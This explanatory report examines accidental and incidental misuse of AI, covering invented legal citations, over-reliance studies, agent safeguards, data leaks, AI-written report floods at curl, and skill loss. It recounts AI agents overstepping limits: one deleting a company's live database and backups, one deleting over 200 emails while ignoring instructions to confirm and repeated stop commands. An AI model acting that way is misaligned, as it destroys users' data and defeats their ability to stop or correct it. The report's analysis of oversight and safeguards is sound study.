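Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents involving agents, a term they define broadly enough to include many chatbots. They found that what a person could see, stop or undo depended on how much the agent did between the points where the person was involved. The people harmed may never have used the agent, as with the customers cut off by Kiro.

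Users seem to be noticing these problems. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) analysed 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI and found that concern about privacy and security breaches by agents grew between January 2025 and June 2026. The posts can't show how often such breaches happen, because they include fears as well as actual losses and Reddit's users are not typical of the public.

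### Whether better models solve the problem

The latest court figures give some support to Morris and colleagues' expectation that more capable systems will get fewer tasks wrong. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases of invented material in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and, as of late November, 117 in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Fines and publicity may also have made lawyers more careful, and some recent cases may not have reached the database yet.

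Newer models have not always invented fewer citations, however. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. Early versions of GPT-4o invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1, now superseded, did worse than they had, inventing 6.57% of its citations. Newer models also cited more cases per document, which can cancel out the benefit of a lower error rate per citation. If errors are independent, a document with ten citations and an error rate of 6.57% has about an even chance of containing at least one fake (1 − 0.9343¹⁰ ≈ 0.49).

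The errors that remain may be harder to catch. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. The cases they cited were real, so software that looks up citations would not flag these errors. Only a lawyer who knew the dispute could spot a needless concession, and a polished document gives that lawyer less reason to look.

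There is less direct evidence on whether people check a better model's work less. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed wrong suggestions after a run of correct ones, but the researchers didn't vary the system's accuracy to measure its effect on checking. Wang and colleagues found incidents in which supervision lapsed while an agent was still performing as expected. That fits the idea that good performance reduces vigilance, though we can't tell from incident records how many people kept checking and prevented harm.

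Better models probably reduce the total harm from wrong belief when people use them for the same work as before. The arithmetic shows that, to cancel the benefit, checking would have to decline almost as fast as accuracy improves. Wolfe's experiment suggests that checking usually doesn't decline that fast when people still have to look. Better models could also reduce harm from unclear requests if they ask about missing details.

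Excessive access is different because users can respond to better performance by removing the approval step or giving an agent access to more accounts. An agent that goes wrong once in 10,000 tasks will still eventually delete something if enough people use it, and the loss will be greater for users who gave it access to everything and kept no backup.

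## Safeguards against accidental misuse

Someone who misuses AI by accident doesn't want the harm that follows. A lawyer who learns that a citation is fake, for example, will usually remove it. Warnings and questions that leave the decision to the user can therefore work as safeguards against accidents, though a fraudster would ignore a warning that cloned voices can deceive people. Refusals and account bans, which developers use against malicious users, do little to prevent accidents because the requests behind most of them look harmless.

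Well-meaning people can still be careless, and many turn off a safeguard that keeps interrupting them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with the company's coding agent start in a mode that skips requests for permission. A safeguard against accidents therefore has to require little effort from users or work without their attention.

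### Displayed uncertainty and sources

A chatbot can mark some answers as doubtful, so that people know which ones to check. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, and it marks 200 answers, including 70 of the wrong ones. A user who checks only the marked answers can find 70 of the 100 errors by checking 200 answers instead of 1,000. But the other 30 errors become harder to find, because the lack of a warning makes those answers look safe.

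Showing users that an AI is uncertain has had mixed results in tests. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, lists displays of uncertainty among the measures that had no effect.

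Explanations and sources help mainly when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. According to *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance by making people trust the system more. A link to the exact paragraph of a court judgment is therefore likely to be more useful than a link to the whole judgment, although a reader in a hurry may not open either link.

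### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others had to make their own decision first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

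When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were immediately shown its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. The share of correct answers on these items was 8% with immediate suggestions, 27% with the forcing designs and 49% with no AI. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, the forcing designs did not significantly reduce agreement with wrong advice. They also did not significantly change accuracy across all the meals, where both groups with AI did better than people without it.

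Later trials suggest that the effectiveness of forcing designs depends heavily on their details. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) had more success by forcing people to consider the advice closely only when their trust in the AI was high, which improved both their reliance on the AI and the accuracy of their final decisions.

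*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking people questions about an AI's plan for a piece of writing reduces over-reliance. The researchers divided 214 people into four groups. One answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and the last did neither. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But the group that answered only those questions significantly outperformed only the "what if" group, not the group with no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful,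 although the "what if" group missed the most errors.

Deciding first also uses some of the time AI is supposed to save, and the user must be able to do the task without AI. A radiologist can read a scan before seeing the software's result, but a patient usually can't make a diagnosis before asking a chatbot for one.

### Training and independent checks

Training seems to work better when people experience a failure than when they only hear that failures happen. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. The experiment was small and predates chatbots. The doctors in Pakistan accepted planted errors despite their AI training, but that trial had no untrained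 group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

An independent check uses evidence that doesn't come from the AI's answer. Someone can look up a citation in a legal database, test a program or ask a colleague to solve the problem separately. Wang and colleagues describe an agent from the company Lovable that wrote a reversed access check, which let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw. A test that tried to open a private page without permission would probably have exposed it, even if the code looked convincing.

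A second check helps most when it is unlikely to miss the same errors as the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, 9% get past both. If they miss the same errors, 30% still get through. Two people who read the same fluent summary without opening its sources are likely to miss many of the same errors, and so are two similar models.

### Limits on access, backups and undo

Giving an agent access only to what it needs for the current task prevents some accidents completely, because an agent that can't open the live customer database can't delete it. A written prohibition is weaker because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an agent weighs it against its other instructions.

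People often don't know how much access they have granted. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a coding agent was doing routine work on a test system at the company PocketOS. It found a digital key that was meant for managing web domains but also allowed its user to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's live database and the backups on the same storage service. Separate keys for test and live systems would have prevented the deletion, and a backup that the key couldn't reach would have made it much less serious.

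A sandbox is an isolated space where an agent can work without affecting anything outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need the internet. Users who find a sandbox inconvenient may give the agent full access instead.

A system can undo an action only if it keeps what it needs to reverse it. A file service can hold deleted files for a month, and an email program can delay sending for a few minutes. In the Antigravity case, the agent's command bypassed the recycle bin, so most recovery attempts failed. Some actions are hard to reverse even with good backups. Wang and colleagues mention an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while exploring a booking system and couldn't restore the person's place.

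### Confirmation and routine approval

A confirmation step pauses an agent before a payment, deletion or other serious action until the user agrees. Software outside the model has to enforce the pause. Wang and colleagues describe a safety researcher at Meta who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent deleted emails from her inbox anyway and ignored her repeated commands to stop. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

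Even an enforced pause relies on the user to recognise a bad action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Users who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. In another group, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the user, including all seven. Users in this group blocked them 53.9% of the time.

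A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. They mostly chose the rule "ask", then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan did not assign everyone to groups at random, so the differences between the groups are less certain than the high approval rates in all three. Some approvals may also have been sensible. For example, most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't require but many travellers would welcome.

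People did much worse in Anthropic's test of its own coding agent. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. They also had to interpret technical commands, while Yan's participants saw plain-language descriptions.

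Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in everyday use. Most requests are harmless, so people who approve without reading are usually right to approve, and each harmless request gives them less reason to read the next one. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same habit among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for code written by people fell over roughly the same months. Yu and colleagues could not measure the quality of the agents' code, so reviewers may have had good reason to relax.

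People may stay more alert if agents ask for approval less often and about bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests, although many of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs. Its agents can edit files within a project without asking, but they must always ask before changing files elsewhere or submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

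### Automatic checks on actions

Shah and colleagues use "shield" to mean a system that verifies an AI's actions are safe before they take effect. In their example, a shield helped keep conditions in data centres within safe operating limits while an AI controlled the cooling. Engineers can express these limits as numbers, such as a maximum temperature. But no simple number separates deleting an unwanted file from deleting a valuable one, so shields for general agents often use another AI model to judge each action.

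Claude Code's version automatically allows actions such as reading files and editing within the project. A model assesses riskier actions in two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and the model then reasons more carefully about those actions. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve something dangerous. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user to decide.

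In the test with 1,053 testers, the automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. People caught only six that it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The check did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which agents had gone beyond what Anthropic's staff wanted, missing 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The check also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

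Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and still recommends careful human review for high-stakes systems. Safeguards that rely on users' decisions can also fail. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged every action that went too far, but users then approved almost half of them. For actions that are both dangerous and rarely necessary, a block that the user must deliberately remove is safer than asking the user for approval.

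### Court rules and sanctions

Lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before chatbots. In US federal courts, a lawyer's signature certifies that the legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas also began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. England's High Court warned in 2025 that lawyers who cite fake cases risk contempt proceedings and, in the worst instances, referral to the police.

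Some judges doubt that small penalties are enough. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 case in Alabama, Judge Anna Manasco removed three lawyers from the case over invented citations. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would not be so many earlier cases.

The data partly support her view. Charlotin's database recorded a handful of cases in 2023 and hundreds of new ones a quarter by early 2026, despite widely reported fines. New cases have fallen since then, perhaps partly because of sanctions but probably more because of better models and tools. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI in each period, so the rate of errors per AI-assisted filing could have fallen much earlier.

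Professional discipline also doesn't apply to most of the people in the database, because they represented themselves and have no licence to lose. Software that looked up every citation when a document arrived at court would catch invented cases from both lawyers and non-lawyers, including those who didn't know they had a duty to check.

### Oversight and literacy duties in the EU

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), override the output and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must usually confirm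 a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the amendments adopted that year postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Most everyday uses of chatbots and coding agents fall outside both groups.

A broader duty on AI literacy took effect on 2 February 2025. Its original wording requires AI providers, and organisations that use AI, to do their best to give staff a sufficient understanding of it. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments would have replaced this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. Neither version sets an amount of training or requires evidence that staff catch more errors afterwards. The course that the doctors in Pakistan took would probably have satisfied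 the original duty.

### Whether people can do the overseeing

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they defer to wrong advice and often override good advice. He also thinks the policies do harm, since the promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed system and then blame the person operating it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

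One reply is that whether oversight works depends on the conditions. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Someone who approves a technical command after 50 similar requests lacks at least one of these. The experienced physicians who stayed accurate despite bad advice about skin disease had much more information, including their own knowledge and a picture of the patient's skin.

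Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price pointed out in 2023 that people in automated systems have roles besides correcting errors. They can explain a decision to the person it affects, treat that person with respect and take responsibility. These are good reasons to involve a human in refusing someone a benefit, but filling these roles doesn't make the refusal more accurate.

Green's demand for evidence still stands after both replies, and it is not hard to meet. An organisation can plant known errors in the work and count how many its overseers catch, as Anthropic did with its testers. Airports similarly add images of weapons to baggage scans, which also gives screeners more practice at finding things that rarely turn up.

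### Ranking the measures

The order below reflects how well the evidence shows that each measure prevents harm.

| Measure | Main evidence | If the user is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access, separate test systems | direct technical effect, supported by incidents | works once someone has set it up |
| Separate backups and undo | direct technical effect, supported by incidents | works for reversible harm |
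| Automatic check on actions | large test by the developer, smaller set of real cases | mostly works |
| Independent check of output | direct effect on errors it can detect | works if it runs automatically |
| Deciding first | several trials with mixed results | may become a formality |
| Confirmation requests | experiments showing many missed errors | mostly fails |
| Training | one small experiment, little evidence for chatbots | mostly fails |
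| Displayed uncertainty and sources | mixed results | mostly fails |
| Court sanctions | counts before and after, with other causes | may make some people more careful |

The top two measures have had fewer controlled trials than some ranked below them, but nobody needs a trial to know that an agent without access to a file can't delete it. Neither measure protects against a false answer that someone believes, so automatic checks of output are the best protection for careless readers. Many important answers, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy, can't be checked against a database. Those still need review by a knowledgeable person with enough time, even though people miss many errors.

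Measures that work for careless users still require careful setup. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder is unlikely to create separate access keys or test a backup, so the agent's default settings matter more than the advice in its manual.

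## Incidental misuse: harm as a side effect, and how to limit it

In incidental misuse, the user gets the result they wanted, but the harm falls on somebody else or on the same user much later. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality. Their usual example is a factory that saves money by polluting a river. The factory's owners may be neither malicious nor mistaken. A lawyer who gets into trouble over a fake citation has a strong reason to check the next one, but people who get what they wanted from AI have no such reason to change, even if their use does harm.

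Many ordinary uses of AI have this structure.

| Use | What the user gains | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting a confidential file into a chatbot | a quick summary or analysis | the employer, and the people named in the file |
| Sending out AI-written reports, reviews or applications | a chance of a reward or a job, or simply less work | whoever has to read them or depends on them |
| Letting AI do work that used to exercise a skill | finished work sooner | the user later, and people who depend on the user's skill |

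Greater accuracy should reduce accidental misuse, but it does little to reduce incidental misuse, because the AI already does the task correctly and the harm is a side effect. A better tool can even increase the harm, since people use it more.

### Foreseen and unforeseen side effects

Telling users about a side effect they didn't foresee can prevent it if they care about the harm. An employee who pastes customer records into a free chatbot might stop once a colleague explains that the chatbot may keep what people type. If the employee already knows this and has a report due in an hour, they need a safer tool that is just as quick. Surveys rarely separate these two cases. ASIS International describes a survey in which 43% of respondents said they share sensitive workplace information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge, but the figure doesn't show how many of them understood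 the risk.

Some side effects surprise everyone, including the developer. Rowe and colleagues point out that pre-release risk assessments often can't anticipate harms that emerge over long periods or in particular settings. Their analysis of Reddit posts found complaints about employers adopting AI too early and about grief when companies discontinued companion chatbots. But complaints are a poor guide to lost skills, because a doctor who has become slightly worse at spotting tumours, for example, probably won't notice.

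### How confidential data leaves an organisation

Text typed into a chatbot usually goes to another company's servers, and what happens to it there depends on the service's terms and the account's settings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about this in September 2026. Heaton (2026) explains in *Your policy is why they went around you* that a consumer AI service may keep the information or use it to improve the service unless specific privacy controls are in place. The employer then has to rely on a company with which it may have no contract, and a customer whose details are in the text has no say in how they are used.

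In March 2025, a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT. It had more than 12,000 rows of information about people in a programme for flood-damaged homes, including names, contact details and some health information. The authority told the public in October that the upload could affect up to 3,000 people, and that it had no evidence of anyone making the data public. The upload put flood victims at risk even if ChatGPT did what the contractor wanted.

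Most measurements of how often this happens come from companies that sell software to prevent leaks and so have an interest in high numbers. Harmonic Security analysed a million prompts and 20,000 files that workers in the United States and Britain had sent to AI tools. According to SC Media's *Almost a quarter of the files workers upload to AI*, more than 4% of the prompts and nearly 22% of the files contained sensitive information. PPC Land's *Nearly half of enterprise AI runs on personal accounts, study finds* reports that another vendor, LayerX, found financial data in 0.96% of conversations and IT and security data, such as access keys, in 0.94%.

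If 1,000 employees each send ten prompts a day and 4% of the prompts contain something sensitive, the company sends out 400 sensitive prompts a day. Each employee averages fewer than one every two days and may never think of it as a habit.

The number of incidents is also growing. IT Pro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports that the average organisation monitored by the security company Netskope had 223 incidents a month in which users sent sensitive data to AI apps. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Zscaler, another security company, detected over 410 million violations of data rules involving ChatGPT in 2025, about twice as many as the year before.

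Zscaler counts a violation when software finds something in outgoing data that breaks a company's rules. Some of these alarms must be false, and in other cases the software blocked the upload and prevented a leak. The counts show how often people try to send sensitive data, but there is very little public evidence on how often an outsider gets to read it.

### Bans, approved tools and data filters

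Many companies first tried banning the tools. In spring 2023, staff in Samsung's semiconductor business pasted source code and a meeting transcript into ChatGPT within weeks of getting permission to use it. Samsung limited how much text employees could send at once, then banned generative AI tools on company devices while it developed its own.

Bans are hard to enforce because employees have phones and personal accounts. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers a survey in which two thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using AI tools that their employers had banned. According to a figure Heaton cites, 71% of British employees have used tools their employer hadn't approved. These surveys don't show how much people would have used the tools without a ban, so bans may still have reduced use, but they also lead employees to hide their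 use from employers.

Heaton argues that most people who paste a contract or a customer's email into a public AI tool have a job to do and no better option. The obvious remedy is an approved tool that works as well as the public one, with contract terms that stop the provider from training on the company's data and let the company have it deleted.

Approved tools have changed which accounts people use more clearly than what they paste into AI. Netskope found that people now use personal accounts less, although 47% of users still have at least some of their AI conversations through them. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes a higher figure from the telecoms company Verizon, which found that 67% of users reached AI services from work devices through non-corporate accounts. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the companies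 monitor different organisations and the data in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) end in October 2025. In Netskope's data, incidents more than doubled while the use of personal accounts fell, but total AI use also grew, so incidents per prompt may not have risen.

A survey for the security company BlackFog suggests that approving AI tools is not enough to prevent data exposure. Of the security leaders surveyed, 47% had seen an AI tool expose sensitive data at their organisation, and 77% of these incidents involved an approved tool (Coker, 2026, *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Too*). The survey covered 400 IT security decision-makers at British and American companies with more than 500 employees (Mitchell, 2026, *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*). People probably use approved tools most, so the 77% doesn't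 mean that these tools are riskier than others.

In the same survey, almost all the organisations (98%) had a policy on AI use, but only 56% backed it with comprehensive technical controls. Of those surveyed, 35% had a written policy listing what staff must not type into a prompt but nothing to enforce it.

A filter that checks outgoing text works whether or not the employee remembers the policy. It can easily recognise card numbers and access keys because they have fixed formats, but a paragraph about an unannounced merger is harder to detect. A filter on a work laptop also can't see what someone types into a phone. Filters therefore work best alongside an approved tool that people want to use, with storage and training switched off by default. The vendors' figures count attempts and exposures, so they can't show how many leaks this combination prevents.

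### Floods of submissions

Journals, employers and software projects that accept submissions from strangers have long relied on the effort of writing to limit how many they receive. AI removes most of that effort, but reading each submission still takes almost as much work.

Suppose a software project receives 100 reports of security flaws. Each takes an hour to assess, and only five are valid, so reviewers spend 95 hours on invalid reports. If each report took three hours to write, the senders spent 300 hours in total, and few would continue with so little success. If AI cuts the writing time to five minutes per report, the senders spend just over eight hours in total, and each hour they spend takes up 12 hours of the reviewers' time.

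A reward makes this worse. If a valid report earns $1,000 and one in 20 is valid, each report is worth $50 to the sender on average. That is about $17 an hour for someone who writes reports without AI and $600 for someone who uses it. The sender doesn't need to check the reports, because the reviewers will do it for free.

The curl project has documented such a flood in unusual detail. Curl is a free program and software library for transferring data, with many billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, said in January 2026 that more than 15% of its security reports had once described real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. In a talk that October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he showed an AI-written report about a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. Each report takes hours or days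 to assess, so the example's figure of one hour is an underestimate.

Peer reviewers may cut corners by having AI write their reviews. The detection company Pangram estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were entirely AI-generated. Detection software makes mistakes, but even half that share would mean thousands of reviews. The reviewer saves an afternoon, but an author who may have worked on the paper for a year gets a verdict that no person has thought about.

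Job applications show how AI use can harm people who don't use it themselves. In 2025, the New York Times reported that LinkedIn was handling about 11,000 applications a minute, 45% more than a year earlier. The economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website for short-term jobs. Before language models, employers favoured letters tailored to the job, and workers who wrote them were more likely to complete the work. In letters written with AI, tailoring no longer indicated whether a worker was likely to do so. Galdin and Silbert estimated that if employers could learn nothing from written applications, they would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

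If one able applicant stops using AI, employers will still distrust everyone's letters. To that extent, the problem is structural, and no single user can solve it.

### What happened when curl tried to stop the flood

Curl first tried to change the reporters' behaviour. According to LWN, a news site about free software, the project used a form that required them to declare any use of AI. That worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. The project banned people who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

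The worthless reports soon stopped. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by April the share describing real vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%. The end of the rewards may have played a part, but developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend towards more and better reports. So better AI models probably explain much of the change.

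They did not reduce the work. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg mentioned about ten new reports a day. If each took half a day, they would keep five people busy full time.

People often advise Stenberg to ignore AI-written reports. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg replies that most are now accurate, and that he would betray curl's users if he left a real flaw unfixed because an AI found it. This makes the many recent reports a less clear case of misuse than the fake ones of 2025. The senders still add work for a tired team, but they also make the software safer.

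A batch of reports from November shows that the benefit is mixed. The curl project had asked to join a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source software, and it received 45 vulnerability reports in one email. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
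| Completely wrong (the suggested fix would have created the flaw) | 1 |

At an hour each, the four reports that contained no real fault would have taken four hours, compared with 95 in the example. Most of the work went into real but trivial faults that no user had run into. Stenberg thinks the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this minor.

The curl project has since tried to spread the work and slow it down. Since 26 October, it has asked people to post vulnerabilities of low or medium severity publicly, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws and says that the work per report won't shrink. The project has also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time. Both measures are too recent to judge.

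### Fees, caps and reputation

A refundable deposit makes the sender share the reviewer's risk. Suppose the project in the example requires a $60 deposit with each report and refunds it if the report is valid. A careless sender who is right 5% of the time earns an average of $50 per report but loses $57 in deposits. A careful sender who is right half the time earns $500 and loses $30. The deposit makes careless reporting unprofitable and has little effect on the careful sender's earnings.

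A deposit would do less for curl today. Most recent reports describe something real, so the project would have to decide whether to refund the deposit for an ordinary bug. If it does, the flood of reports will continue, but if it doesn't, people may stop reporting bugs that are worth fixing. Deposits also keep out skilled students and people in poor countries who can't afford them.

Some institutions charge or limit only people who submit many papers or grant applications. The 2026 IJCAI conference on AI set a $100 fee per paper but waived it if none of the authors appeared on another submission. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Few researchers had been submitting more than six, so the cap stops extreme cases without reducing the total much.

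Bans like curl's have little effect on senders who can open a new account for free. Reputation checks address this by allowing a new account only one report until somebody has confirmed it, so opening another account gains the sender very little. Genuine newcomers also have to wait, though, and some may have found something urgent.

### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an expert's skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced software that points out possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the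 three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall was six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies at the centres also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. Doctors used to on-screen prompts may instead have looked less carefully on days without them, which should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

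The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they did 47% of their colonoscopies without the software in the later period. If AI caused the drop, regular practice without it, the obvious safeguard, didn't prevent the harm.

Aviation has tried practice for longer. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. A year later, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who followed the flight closely while the automation was on seemed to keep these mental skills better. Practice therefore needs to include judgement as well as movements. A doctor might get more from predicting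 what the software will flag than from working without it for an occasional day.

### Learning with AI

Students can fail to learn a skill if they have AI do the exercises that would have taught it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils in maths classes at a Turkish high school. Pupils who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot got 48% better marks on the practice problems than pupils without AI. In a later exam where nobody could use AI, they got 17% worse marks than the pupils who had practised without it, and they didn't realise they had learned less.

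Another group had a version that gave hints written by teachers instead of answers. Their practice marks were 127% better, and in the exam they did about as well as pupils who had never had AI. The hints removed the harm without requiring self-control from the pupils, but didn't improve learning.

It is hard to generalise from this. In November 2026, Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* described a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

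New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on AI in September 2026, Education Week reported that month. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. It is too early to know their effect on learning.

New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 and dropped the block four months later, when the head of the city's schools said it had overlooked the technology's potential. A block like that doesn't cover homework, where pupils are most likely to let AI write their essays. Supervised writing in class does more to ensure that pupils practise.

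The evidence from Turkey and Stanford supports restricting only some kinds of use better than it supports a complete ban, because a ban also removes explanations and extra practice. Such a rule is harder to apply to young children, who may not be able to tell help from a finished answer, so New York's choice to restrict only the lower years is defensible.

### Whether lost skills matter

People have given up many skills without regret. Few drivers can adjust a carburettor, and few engineers can use a slide rule. Fears about calculators in schools turned out to be mostly wrong. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching kept their pencil-and-paper skills in every school year except the fourth.

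One could make the same reply about colonoscopy. If the software is always available, the relevant measure is how many growths the doctor and the software find together. In the months after the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using it, compared with 22.4% on days without it. Randomised trials elsewhere have also generally found that such software raises detection. But 25.3% is below the 28.4% that the same centres achieved before they had the software. The two periods aren't strictly comparable, so the gap may mean nothing, but if it is real, patients were worse off even when doctors used the software.

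The reply works for calculators because they almost never give a wrong answer to the sum someone typed in. A person who relies on a chatbot or a detection system still needs enough skill to catch its errors and to cope when it is unavailable. Losing the ability to draft a routine letter by hand probably matters very little, but doctors need to be able to tell whether a diagnosis is plausible until the system makes so few mistakes that their check adds nothing.

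### Why warnings and refusals do little

Warnings and refusals apply to one request at a time, and in incidental misuse each request usually looks harmless. More than nine in ten prompts in Harmonic's sample contained nothing sensitive, so a warning on every prompt would nearly always be irrelevant, and people would learn to click past it. A request to tidy up a bug report doesn't show whether the sender has posted 20 others that day. A request for an essay on *Macbeth* may come from a pupil avoiding homework or from a teacher preparing a lesson. Refusing all such requests would block a lot of useful work to prevent a harm that comes mostly from many requests added together.

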